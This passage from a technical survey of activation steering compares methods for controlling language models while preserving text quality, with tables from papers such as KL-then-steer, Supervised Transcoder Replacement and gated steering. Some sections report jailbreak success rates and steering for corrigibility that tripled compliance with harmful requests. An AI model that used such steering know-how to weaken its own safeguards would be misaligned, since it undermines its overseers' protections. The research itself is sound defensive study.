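| None (difference of means) | 1.16 / 1.06 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| Language modelling on target examples | 1.70 / 1.45 | 1.58 / 1.58 |
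| RePS | 1.70 / 1.56 | 1.74 / 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.85 / 1.65 | 1.81 / 1.65 |

On Qwen, SPLIT's concept rating was 0.075 higher than RePS's, but its harmonic mean was only 0.009 higher, so its advantage was mostly in control. Both differences were larger on Gemma. When Xu, Wu and colleagues used the same objectives to train changes to Gemma's weights instead, RePS had a slightly higher harmonic mean. The main comparisons don't include SPLIT without λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋, so they can't show how much those terms preserve text quality. They also don't measure diversity.

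### Keeping concepts apart

A different kind of penalty applies when one network produces the steering for many concepts. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained such a network, called FLAS. It reads the current activation and a written description of the concept and computes a push. FLAS makes part of this push, recomputes it from the new activation, and normally does this three times:

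hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/3) × push(hₖ, concept, time).

The flow time T plays the role of α. Unlike a fixed vector, the push can differ between tokens and change direction during the flow. Training used examples of about 16,000 concepts, with T drawn at random between 0.5 and 2.

Training minimizes the language-modelling loss on texts that show the concept, plus 0.1 times a "diversity loss". This second term is the average cosine similarity between the final pushes for different concepts, and doesn't measure how varied the texts are. Without this term, early training can settle on nearly the same push for every concept. If the pushes for two concepts are (3, 1) and (3, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.8 and only the smaller component distinguishes them.

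Jin and colleagues removed only this penalty from the method. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with concepts absent from training, the harmonic mean at T = 2 fell from 1.015 to 0.932. The difference was much larger at T = 4, twice the longest time used in training, where fluency was about 0.85 with the penalty and about 0.2 without it. The concept rating reached 1.33 at T = 4 with the penalty, but without it the rating peaked near 1.05 at T ≈ 1.5 and then declined.

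The penalty improved both control and fluency at high strength, and the sweep over T is stronger evidence for this than a comparison at one setting would be. A shared component that adds length without identifying the concept would explain the result, since a longer flow time amplifies that component too. Fluency was still poor with the penalty, at 0.85 out of 2. The claim that FLAS remains stable up to T = 4 holds better for the larger Gemma model.

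At T = 2, FLAS also scored higher than *AxBench* prompting on concepts absent from training. The difference was large on the 2-billion-parameter model (1.015 against 0.762) but small on the 9-billion-parameter model (1.113 against 1.091). These scores are harmonic means at one strength, so they don't show how the methods compare in text quality at equal control.

### Choosing vectors by their measured effects

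Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, give another example of an SAE feature that steers towards something other than what it detects. It responds to months in dates, but steering with it made a model write the digits of years, which usually come next. Their method, SAE-TS, chooses a vector by its effect on the text:

1. Take 50,000 different directions, and scale each one so that steering with it raises the model's cross-entropy by 0.5.
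2. Generate text with each, run that text through the unsteered model, and record how much the average activation of every SAE feature has changed.
3. Fit a linear function, y = xM + b, that predicts these changes from the steering direction x.
4. To steer towards feature j, use the column of M for that feature, scaled to length 1. Then subtract another vector of length 1, calculated from b, that represents changes common to steering in general.

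The method doesn't explicitly penalize damage, but the scaling in the first step has a similar effect. A direction that disrupts the model reaches the limit at a small strength, so its measured effect on the target feature is small. In the two-dimensional example, a push along the first coordinate reaches a KL divergence of 0.5 at length 1 and gains 1. A push along the second coordinate reaches it at length 1/3 and gains 1/3. A linear fit to these two results, which doesn't require calculating F, gives the direction (1, 1/3). At the same KL divergence, this direction gains 0.94, most of the way from 0.63 to the best possible 1.05.

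Chalnev and colleagues tested nine topics on base models, using 32-token continuations of "I think". A judge rated behaviour and coherence, and the score is the product of the two ratings, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The table shows each method's average score over the topics, using its best strength for each topic.

| Method | Gemma 2 (2 billion) | Gemma 2 (9 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE decoder direction | 0.129 | 0.218 |
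| Difference of means | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.338 |

On the larger model, difference of means did best on four of the nine topics and tied on one, so the advantage was far from uniform. Chalnev and colleagues also plotted coherence against behaviour over a range of strengths, so the methods can be compared at similar levels of control.

Part of the gain in coherence may be an artefact. On the smaller model, the coherence rating rose from 0.64 without steering to about 0.71 at moderate strength. Steering with only the vector that is subtracted in the fourth step raised the rating just as much, and filled the text with proper nouns. Chalnev and colleagues suggest that the judge may have given higher ratings because of the names instead of better writing.

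They also tried using the fitted function to find a vector that would change only the target feature. The vector's average score on the smaller model was only 0.120. Noise in the fit could be one reason, but the aim itself may be wrong. Text about weddings normally mentions marriage, invitations and relatives, so a vector that must leave all those features unchanged can do little to produce such text. Penalizing every side effect can therefore suppress changes that are part of the target.

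*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applies a penalty one stage earlier, when training the SAE. A small penalty on the squared weights of the encoder and decoder roughly doubled the success rate of steering in Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters. It also increased the share of features that three training runs had in common. Features that appear in only one run may partly reflect chance, so having a smaller share of them could explain why steering improved.

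With the penalty, the average interpretability score barely changed, but features' scores better predicted which ones would steer successfully. This qualifies Wang and colleagues' finding that interpretability and steering success are weakly linked, since they did not vary weight penalties. Comparing results with and without the penalty directly tests regularisation, but the reported gain is in steering success, not in fluency or diversity. A weight penalty does not measure text quality, so there is little reason to expect it to reduce the damage at a given level of control.

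### Regularisation, supervision and data

Some studies hold the data fixed, which helps separate the effect of a penalty from that of better supervision. Jin and colleagues did this when they removed the diversity loss from FLAS. They also kept the objective fixed and varied the number of training concepts from 9 to 16,000. More concepts mainly raised the concept rating, while relevance and fluency stayed roughly the same. FLAS overtook prompting only somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. For FLAS, then, more data mostly improved control, and the diversity loss kept the text from collapsing at high strength.

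Applying all of the steering in one step also reduced the harmonic mean, from 1.015 to 0.837, about twice the reduction from removing the diversity loss.

Fawzi and colleagues compared *PIVOT* with BiPO, an existing preference method, training both on the same pairs for the same number of steps. *PIVOT* produced the target move more often for all seven moves. Because the pairs were identical, the advantage must come from how *PIVOT* trains on them, probably from adding pairs gradually and giving more weight to moves that the model often confuses with the target. But the test used a single strength for both methods, so if BiPO's vectors were shorter, they also pushed the model less.

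The language-modelling loss can act as both regularisation and supervision, and the two effects are hard to separate even in principle. When the example texts show the target, training the vector to make them more likely steers the output towards the target as well as keeping it fluent. This may be why adding the loss to SAE-SSV improved success along with coherence. A cleaner test would apply the loss only to ordinary text unrelated to the target, so that it could protect fluency without also training the vector to steer.

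### Penalties and diversity between outputs

Most of these penalties do little to stop a model from giving the same good answer every time. A language-modelling loss falls as the example texts become more likely, and the easiest way to make them more likely may be to imitate whatever they have in common. Chalnev and colleagues saw this kind of narrowing but did not measure it. When applied too strongly, the vector for London produced text almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions there.

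A KL penalty on whole answers discourages repetition. Suppose an unsteered model has 100 equally likely answers to a prompt, 20 of which show the target. A steered model that chooses evenly among those 20 has a KL divergence of log 5, or about 1.6, from the unsteered model. A model that always gives the same one of the 20 has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, although it shows the target just as often. MISVO uses a penalty of this type, and its diversity scores fit this argument, but they don't show how much of the diversity the penalty preserved.

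## Can the model be trained to tolerate steering?

Penalties on the steering vector alone do not change the model, so its later layers still receive activations that never occurred in training. Researchers can instead train those layers or the whole model so that steering does less harm to the text. This gives up one of steering's advantages, that it leaves the weights unchanged, so they have to test the new model both with and without steering.

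### KL-then-steer

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, introduced the idea as KL-then-steer (KTS). They wanted to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model harder to trick into harmful answers, but vectors strong enough to do this also made its ordinary answers worse. KTS first fine-tunes the model so that steering changes its ordinary answers less, and then steers it. Each training step works as follows:

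1. Choose a concept at random, such as crime or anger. Build a difference-of-means vector from 5 to 10 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence about the concept and one about something harmless, such as tennis.
2. Multiply the vector by a random strength between −c and c, and add it to the activations while the model processes a batch of ordinary requests. In one batch out of eight, on average, leave the vector out.
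3. Adjust a low-rank adapter to reduce the penalty KL(P_v ‖ P₀), where P_v is the next-token distribution of the model in training, with the vector v added, and P₀ is that of the original model without steering.

Reducing this penalty to zero on every input would also cancel the wanted effect. Stickland and colleagues explain that the wanted effect survives because the training requests are everyday questions, which look quite different from attempts to trick the model. If the adapter learned to cancel 90% of a push on everyday questions but only 20% on such attempts, a push of 10 would act like a push of 1 on everyday questions and a push of 8 on attempts to trick the model.

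The same reasoning suggests that KTS suits targets that matter only on unusual inputs. If the target is a cheerful tone in everyday conversation, training cancels the effect of steering on the same requests where it should work. KTS might well fail, therefore, at the concept steering that most of the studies above examine.

The random sign and the unsteered batches keep the adapter from learning a fixed offset. If every batch received the same push v, the adapter could learn to add −v every time, which would leave the model off by −v when it wasn't steered. Without steering, the original model scored 6.53 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions whose answers GPT-4 rates out of 10. The KTS model scored 6.63, or 6.44 when it was trained without unsteered batches.

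The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded, and the MT-Bench score at the same steering strength.

| Model | Strength | Standard attacks | Stronger attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KTS | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KTS | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KTS | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

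At a steering strength of 0.75, the original model and the KTS model resist the attacks equally well, so their MT-Bench scores are comparable. Steering lowered the original model's score by 1.86 points, and KTS recovered 0.50 of them, or about a quarter. KTS looks much better on the standard attacks alone. On those, KTS at 0.5 almost matched the original model at 0.75, and its MT-Bench score was only 0.10 below the unsteered original model's. But at 0.5 it barely resisted the stronger attack, so how much KTS helps depends on the attack used to measure control.

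The 44% reduction in successful attacks reported in the paper's abstract is for KTS combined with separate fine-tuning for harmlessness. KTS alone, at a strength of 0.5, reduced the success rate of standard attacks by 13%, from 20.3% to 17.7%. The four combinations in the results tables reduced it by 20% to 48%, and the one with the largest reduction had an MT-Bench score of 6.10.

The evidence from a second target is more encouraging. Stickland and colleagues steered the same KTS model against sycophancy, using questions to which the user had suggested a random answer. At a strength of 1, the KTS model chose the suggested answer 35% of the time, compared with 41% for the original model. It also gave more correct answers (41% against 37%) and had a higher MT-Bench score (6.61 against 6.45). Training had not included this vector, so KTS seems to reduce the side effects of more than just the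 vectors used in training, although one further target in one model is a small sample.

### Preventative steering

Preventative steering, introduced by Chen, Arditi and colleagues in *Persona Vectors* (2025), makes use of the fixed offset that KTS has to avoid. The paper studies directions that represent character traits. Fine-tuning on flawed data can give a model an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make up facts. To prevent this, the method adds the trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

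Steering a model towards an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can keep the weights from learning that trait. Suppose the activation's component along the trait starts at 0, and the training data would be easiest to predict if it were 3. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they produced a component of 3. If steering already adds 3, the weights don't need to change in that direction, and the component returns to 0 when the steering stops. If steering adds 5, the weights learn an offset of −2, so steering too strongly could leave the model with the opposite trait.

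KTS prepares a model to be steered later, whereas preventative steering happens only during training, and people then use the model unsteered. *Persona Vectors* reports that preventative steering limited the unwanted traits and preserved accuracy on MMLU better than steering against the traits after fine-tuning. This result is a good reason to use the method for repairing a fine-tuning run, but it doesn't show that the resulting model would tolerate steering any better. The method also doesn't provide control that people can adjust between answers.

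### Replacing the component that receives the push

KTS has no term that rewards the wanted effect. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds one and retrains only the feedforward part of the layer where steering takes place. Its method, Supervised Transcoder Replacement, swaps that part for a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder computes a few active features from a large dictionary, but it uses them to reproduce the original feedforward part's output rather than its own input. Steering changes the strengths of 256 chosen features before the transcoder decodes them.

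The training objective has three terms with equal weight:

L = L_target + L_protect + L_off.

- L_target falls as the steered model gives more probability to answers that show the target.
- L_protect is the KL divergence between the original model and the steered one on requests where behaviour should stay the same.
- L_off is the KL divergence between the original model and the new one with steering switched off, averaged over target questions, protected requests and general text.

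Both L_target and L_protect require a steering vector during training, so Yu and colleagues train one together with the transcoder. They then discard it, freeze the transcoder, and fit new vectors to the transcoder with existing steering methods. Those methods need no penalty of their own, because the transcoder has already learned which behaviour to preserve.

The experiments steered two Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.1 towards corrigibility. The protected behaviour was how the models handled harmful requests. Training examples for it came from one safety dataset and test examples from three others. In the table, the first percentage is the average probability of the corrigible answer, and the second is the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests. A "trained vector" is one that an optimiser fitted to the target alone.

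| Condition | Gemma 3 (4 billion) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Gemma 3 (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no steering | 77.1 / 11.4 | 76.7 / 17.2 | 73.2 / 10.9 |
| Replacement, no steering | 78.5 / 10.9 | 79.3 / 16.3 | 78.2 / 11.1 |
| Original, difference of means | 80.3 / 45.9 | 83.2 / 25.8 | 81.5 / 32.8 |
| Replacement, difference of means | 79.5 / 14.5 | 82.2 / 14.4 | 84.1 / 12.3 |
| Original, trained vector | 79.7 / 42.5 | 74.1 / 20.4 | 82.0 / 35.0 |
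| Replacement, trained vector | 79.6 / 14.4 | 84.7 / 15.4 | 84.1 / 12.9 |

Steering the original Gemma models for corrigibility made them comply with three to four times as many harmful requests as they did unsteered. With the replacement, compliance stayed within about three points of the unsteered level, and the target score was about the same or higher. The protection also held on datasets not used in training. Under OPIUM, a steering method with its own protection term, the replacement reduced harmful compliance on both Gemma models (from 38.9% to 13.8% on the smaller one) but hardly at all on Llama.

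However, the replacement raised the target score by 1.4 to 5.0 points without any steering, despite L_off, so part of the control now comes from the weights. Steering with difference of means then added only 1.0, 3.0 and 5.9 points in the three models, compared with 3.2, 6.4 and 8.3 in the originals. Side effects may therefore have fallen partly because steering had less effect. Yu and colleagues used one strength throughout, so their results don't show whether weaker steering of the original models would have been nearly as safe. They also give no results for a transcoder trained without L_protect, so it is unclear whether the protection comes from the penalty or from steering through sparse features.

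The trained vector on Llama is the clearest evidence for the method. It lowered the original model's target score by 2.6 points and increased harmful compliance. On the replacement model, it raised the target score by 5.5 points over the unsteered replacement and slightly reduced harmful compliance.

### Adapting a model to its sparse autoencoder

When steering with SAE features replaces the original activation with the decoded one, as in some forms of clamping, the model loses whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This loss causes some of the damage from steering, independently of the push. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) train the model to compensate for it. They insert a trained autoencoder, freeze it, and train a low-rank adapter to bring the model's predictions back to the original model's, again by minimising KL divergence.

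On Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the adapters removed between 30% and 55% of the increase in cross-entropy that the autoencoder had caused. An adapter on only the next layer gave 88% of the reduction from adapters on all later layers.

Nobody steered the model during this training, so any benefit for steering is a by-product. Chen and colleagues tested it on four features, for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19, with the formula

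h' = h + α(h·v)v.

This multiplies the amount of the feature already present. With α = 3, a component of 2 becomes 8, but a component of 0 stays at 0, so the method can't introduce a concept that is absent. The test measured how much more likely steering made texts about the concept, on a scale where the original likelihoods run from 0 to 100. Adapting the model improved this measure by 2.5 points for Donald Trump and by less than 1 point for each other concept, with little change on unrelated texts. The gains are very small, and likelihood on existing texts is an indirect guide to what the model would write.

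With the autoencoder removed, the adapted models did about as well as the originals on benchmarks. The paper's conclusion that adaptation doesn't harm capability is mostly right. However, the 9-billion-parameter model's MMLU accuracy fell from 70.0% to 68.8%, a drop larger than the standard error of 0.4 points.

### An architecture that discards weak features

The parity-bottleneck transformer goes further by building sparse features into the model from the start. Before every feedforward step, a bottleneck rewrites the activation using at most 48 of more than 30,000 features. Each feature's direction is a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs. The program computes this pattern from the feature's number as needed, which is much faster than storing and loading a learned dictionary at every layer would be.

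Weak disturbances from steering that fail to make the top 48 can still spread through attention, which has no such bottleneck.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* measured the flatter decline in fluency on 100 concepts, with 30 openings from news articles for each. A judge rated concept and fluency from 0 to 2 and was instructed to treat repetition as a fault in fluency. But the study steered the parity model at many layers and the ordinary model only at layer 12, because each did best that way. It also changed the parity model's active features directly, while it added a vector to the ordinary model's residual stream. The comparison is therefore between the two models under their best known steering methods, and the flatter decline could come from many small pushes as easily as from the bottleneck. Steering the ordinary model with small pushes at every layer,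 and publishing its full curve, would help separate these explanations.

Without steering, the two models predict text about equally well, but only because the researchers trained the ordinary model until its loss matched the parity model's. The ordinary model needed 3 billion tokens to reach that loss, and the parity model needed 20 billion.

### Conditional pretraining

Every method so far interferes with a computation that the model learned without interference. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead give the model a separate control input during pretraining. Their 3-billion-parameter model, MANCELLE-3B, has a second network that reads a list of features the upcoming text should or shouldn't have. The main network can read the second network's output at every layer, but the text can't alter that output.

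The features come from a sparse autoencoder for a Gemma 3 model. Removing unclear features and merging similar ones left 844 units, each with a description in words. For every stretch of about 256 tokens in the training data, the team worked out which units were active and gave the model a selection of them before it predicted that stretch. The model also learned to predict the units for the next stretch, so it can supply its own control signal when nobody steers it. To steer the model, a user blends that signal with the units for the target concept.

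The model learns to use the signal only if it helps with prediction. If Y is the next stretch of text, C the text so far and F the signal, the signal can lower the best achievable loss by

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F),

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains. Suppose the text so far leaves cooking and football equally likely as the next subject. A signal that settles the matter removes log 2, or 0.69, of uncertainty. If the text is plainly a recipe, the signal adds almost nothing, and the model has little reason to read it. Castillo and colleagues therefore spliced together pieces of different documents, which makes the earlier text a worse guide to what follows.

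They tested steering with 100 *AxBench* concepts and plotted the concept rating against the harmonic mean of fluency and relevance at 12 strengths. The main comparison was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with similar fine-tuning. MANCELLE-3B expressed concepts more strongly than Pythia did under prompting, low-rank fine-tuning or two kinds of steering vector. Difference of means came close only at strengths that ruined the text. MANCELLE-3B matched the control of prompted Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 models of about its size, but its text quality was lower, which isn't surprising given that those models were trained on over 10 trillion tokens.

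Strong control doesn't require a separate input, though. Pythia fine-tuned on examples of following a steering instruction in the prompt expressed the concepts more strongly than MANCELLE-3B. But the separate input was harder to override with other text in the prompt. After an automated search for wording that would suppress the concept, MANCELLE-3B kept 92% of its concept rating, compared with 85% for the fine-tuned Pythia and 26% for a prompted Qwen2.5.

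Pythia and MANCELLE-3B differ in many ways besides the control input, so the smaller experiment is better evidence. The team trained a 412-million-parameter version with the control input and an ordinary 399-million-parameter model, using the same data and recipe for both. The version with the control input again gave a better combination of control and quality.

None of this makes the model more tolerant of activation steering. When Castillo and colleagues added opposing vectors to the residual stream, the vectors weakened control through the separate input about as much as they weakened ordinary steering. Without steering, MANCELLE-3B also did slightly worse than the fine-tuned Pythia on most benchmarks (35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU). The team attributes this to repeating the same training data nearly ten times.

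### Training cost and diversity

The methods differ enormously in cost, and most of the studies did not rate fluency separately.

| Method | Training | Measures of damage |
|---|---|---|
| KL-then-steer | 200,000 conversations, about 12 hours on one graphics processor | Overall answer quality |
| Preventative steering | A planned fine-tuning run with a vector added | Mainly MMLU accuracy |
| Supervised Transcoder Replacement | One transcoder with 65,536 or 131,072 features; no training time published | Compliance with harmful requests |
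| Adaptation to an SAE | 15 million tokens in the main experiments, low-rank adapter only | Likelihood of unrelated texts |
| Parity bottleneck | A new model, with about 8 to 14 times the training cost of an ordinary one | Fluency |
| Conditional pretraining | A new model on 500 billion tokens, plus 5 to 10% of the computing budget for labelling | Fluency and relevance |

Labelling the data for conditional pretraining takes that little computing only because the pretraining reuses the same 54 billion tokens several times. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling a dataset without repeats would take about half as much computing as the pretraining.

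The main results don't include the diversity of steered text, but the order of the two distributions in the KL penalty suggests what to expect. Suppose the original model has four equally likely continuations, and steering gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each. The divergence of the steered distribution from the original, which KTS penalises, is 1.22. The divergence in the other direction, which Yu and colleagues penalise, is 2.08. If steering reduces the other three continuations to 0.1% each, the KTS penalty rises only to 1.36, near its maximum of log 4 (about 1.39), while the other penalty rises to 3.80 and has no upper limit. Supervised Transcoder Replacement should therefore keep more of the original range of wording, at least on the requests it protects.

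However, both methods compute the penalty on text from a dataset or from the original model. The steered model never continues its own output during training, so the penalty can't directly discourage repetitive loops.

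## Is it enough to adjust steering while the model writes?

Training a vector or a model to preserve text quality takes data, computing time and sometimes a new set of weights, so it is worthwhile only if simpler corrections don't work as well. The simplest corrections keep the same model and usually the same vector, but change how strongly, when or where they apply it. They address different faults of the plain formula h' = h + αv. This formula can make activations too long, keeps adding the vector after the target is already strong, acts on every token, uses the same strength for every input, and changes activations that also carry information unrelated to the target.

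### Limits on length and projection

*A Coin Flip Per Token* uses two safeguards against excessive pushes. One is the rescaling to the original length described earlier. The other limits the activation's projection on the steering vector, s = h'·v (for a v of length 1), by moving it back into a permitted range:

h'' = h' + (ŝ − s)v,

where ŝ is s itself if s lies within the range, and otherwise the nearest limit.

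In the two-dimensional example, a push of 10 takes (3, 4) to (13, 4). Restoring the length to 5 gives about (4.8, 1.5), so the second coordinate, which stands for everything unrelated to the target, loses almost two thirds. Capping the projection at 6 gives (6, 4) instead, and restoring the length then gives about (4.2, 2.8). A cap can therefore stop a push from turning the activation too far towards the target, which restoring the length alone can't do.

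On part of a toxicity test with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the two safeguards and a penalty on repeated tokens together reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30. They also cut repetition of three- and four-token sequences by about two thirds. The paper argues that this did not weaken the steering, because α stayed the same. But a cap weakens the steering whenever it takes effect. The comparison also omits how much toxicity remained, and a smaller α might have reduced perplexity and repetition just as much.

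### Steering only some tokens

*A Coin Flip Per Token* mainly proposes Bernoulli sparse steering, which adds αv to each token with probability p. The experiments used SAE directions to reduce toxicity and to make text fearful or sad, in the same Gemma model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They varied p and kept the strength α fixed. The table shows the results for Gemma.

| Share of tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Rise in probability of fear |
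|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering about half the tokens achieved 90% of the toxicity reduction in the last row, but only 43% of the rise in fear. On Llama, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the full effect on toxicity, while steering about 70% achieved three quarters of the effect on both emotions. The paper concludes that steering every token is largely unnecessary, but these results support that much better for toxicity than for emotion.

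Perplexity and repetition fell as the share of steered tokens fell, but they would also fall if α were lower on every token. Showing that sparse steering is better would require comparing, at the same level of control, sparse steering with weaker steering of every token. The paper reports that the best strength rises as fewer tokens are steered, which raises the question of whether steering a few tokens strongly works as well as steering many weakly.

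Suppose the steering strengths over ten tokens add up to about 10, for example from ten tokens at strength 1 or three at strength 3.3. In the three-word example from the discussion of steering strength, the unsteered model writes a target word ("carrots" or "vegetables") 10% of the time. The results below assume that the ten positions are independent.

| Steering | Total push | Expected target words | Total rise in cross-entropy |
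|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens at 1 | 10 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Three tokens at 3.3 | 9.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Ten tokens at 1.3 | 13 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

The three strong pushes produce more target words than the ten weak ones, because the target's probability rises slowly at first and then steeply as strength increases. They also do almost seven times as much damage. Raising the strength on all ten tokens to 1.3 gives the same control as the strong pushes but raises cross-entropy less than a third as much. The same total strength can have different effects depending on how it is spread across tokens, because neither control nor damage is proportional to strength.

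Real tokens are not independent, though, because a model that has written a few words in the intended style tends to continue that way. Steering early tokens may therefore achieve more than steering later ones. The paper also tested steering only a block of 32 tokens at the start. When the steered tokens made up 27% of the total, this reduced toxicity by 0.230, compared with 0.193 for a random 29%. With fewer steered tokens, random steering did better, reducing toxicity by 0.122 at 11%, compared with 0.105 at 13% for the block. This is probably because the program steered either the whole block or none of it in each text, so at that setting about half the texts received no steering.

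### Matching strength to the text

In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) present an early method for varying steering strength. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for language, safety and formality. When they pushed only the first token towards Italian, the model began with "Due", the Italian for "two", then continued in English with "to the arid climate". Constant steering kept the text in Italian but produced nonsense at a strength of 4.

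Dynamic Activation Composition calculates a new strength for each token:

α = min(KL(P₀‖P₂), 2),

where P₀ is the next-token distribution without steering and P₂ is the distribution at strength 2, both restricted to the likeliest tokens. In the earlier example with "yes" and "no", α would be 0.37. In practice, α usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens, because the text already had the target property and strong steering would have changed little.

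When Scalena and colleagues steered for a language and either unsafe or informal text at the same time, their method gave the best combination of control and perplexity in most cases. However, the divergence between the predictions with and without steering is also large where strong steering would ruin the prediction, so the formula can set a high strength where it is most harmful. The method also needs both predictions before each token, so the model has to run more than once per token.

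In-Distribution Steering, from Vogels and colleagues, chooses the strength according to where the activation would end up:

1. Collect prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour and prompts on which it doesn't. The difference between their mean activations at the last token is the steering vector.
2. Keep only the main directions of variation, which together account for 40% of the variance. Measure distance from the target group in units of that group's spread along each direction (the Mahalanobis distance), and set the limit so that 95% of the group lies within it.
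3. At each token and layer, choose the largest α that keeps the activation within the limit. If no α does, choose the one that brings it closest.
4. Steer only at layers where the vector distinguishes the two groups well.

Suppose the target region is everything within a distance of 2 from the target group's centre at (6, 4), and v = (1, 0). An activation at (3, 4) gets α = 5, which moves it to the far edge of the region at (8, 4). Activations at (7, 4) and (9, 4) get α = 1 and α = −1, which move them to the same point. An activation at (3, 9) can't reach the region by moving along v, so it gets α = 3 and ends at (6, 9), still well outside.

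Vogels and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on three free-text targets: hallucination, refusal and a preference for immediate reward. The control score is the share of answers lacking the target behaviour that steering changed to show it. The score is negative if steering made the behaviour rarer. The table averages the published results over models and targets.

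| Method | Control score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

MERA also adapts to the input by raising the projection on the steering vector to a threshold. Vogels and colleagues tuned that threshold on a spam-detection task and used it for every target, which may explain the poor result. An adaptive method can still steer far too strongly if its calibration doesn't suit the task.

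In-Distribution Steering beat fixed strengths mostly on targets for which those strengths were too weak. For immediate reward, it scored 0.52, against 0.05 for a fixed strength of 1. For refusal, the two scored almost the same (0.86 and 0.84), and the fixed strength had the lower perplexity (5.1 against 5.8). Vogels and colleagues tried only two fixed strengths, so much of their method's lead may come from finding a suitable strength automatically. This is useful because the method needed no separate tuning for each target, but the refusal results don't suggest that it produces better text at equal control.

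### Steering only where the target matters

A fixed push also affects text that has nothing to do with the target. To prevent this, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* trains a small classifier at each layer to distinguish unwanted text from neutral text. The classifier's output for a token, g, lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the steering gets through:

h' = (1 − g)h + gT(h),

where T is any steering operation. With a push of 10, a token with g = 0.05 receives only 0.5, while one with g = 0.9 receives 9. The classifiers in the toxicity experiments needed just 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences.

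The gate can be added to existing steering or trained jointly with the LinEAS maps. Joint training adds the control penalty described earlier, which discourages changes to activations on harmless text. The jointly trained gate is either a sigmoid, which stays between 0 and 1, or a ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and has no upper limit.

The table gives the percentage of toxic output for three models. Each figure is the lowest rate a method reached while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 3%, both relative to the unsteered model.

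| Method | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Gemma 2 (2 billion) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| The same with a gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with a gate added later | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| LinEAS trained with a ReLU gate | 5.2 | 1.6 | 12.9 |
| LinEAS trained with a sigmoid gate | 6.1 | 0.9 | 14.8 |

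A simple difference-of-means vector with a gate beat ungated LinEAS on all three models, although LinEAS is trained end to end. Joint training with the control penalty did better on Gemma than adding a gate to LinEAS afterwards, but slightly worse on both Qwen models. So for this target, most of the benefit came from having a gate at all.

Both limits on quality apply only to non-toxic text, which the gate leaves almost unsteered. They don't cover replies to toxic prompts, where the gate is open and the overall strength can be higher. One of the paper's examples, which steers a model away from bananas, shows that quality can still suffer when the gate is open. With a gate, contrastive activation addition continued an unrelated story about an old man normally, while the ungated version switched to computer programming. But when the prompt was about a monkey that loves bananas, the gated model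 wrote that the monkey lived in a text file.

The gate therefore protects unrelated text better than it protects steered text. Like KL-then-steer, it suits targets that matter only for some inputs.

### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, instead change where in the model they apply steering. The attention part of a layer has several heads. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens separately, and the layer adds up their contributions. In Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found three heads in one layer that strongly influence the model's persona and style. They call these style modulation heads.

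To find these heads, they first compared difference-of-means vectors before and after each part of every layer. The vector for a trait changed direction abruptly after a particular attention layer, usually layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. They then scored each head by the dot product of its contribution with the vector for the whole attention output. Suppose that vector is (3, 1) and three heads contribute (2, 0), (1.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1). Their scores are 6, 4.5 and −0.5, so steering would use only the first two heads. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and chronic helplessness.

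Izawa and colleagues' comparison of steering sites is unusually informative because it covers a range of strengths and uses a judge model's coherence ratings. They took the highest trait score at each coherence level, from 80 out of 100 up to the highest level every site could reach, and averaged these scores. When they steered Qwen to be humorous, the average was 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the feedforward part, 29.6 for steering it after the attention part, and 60.7 for steering only the three heads.

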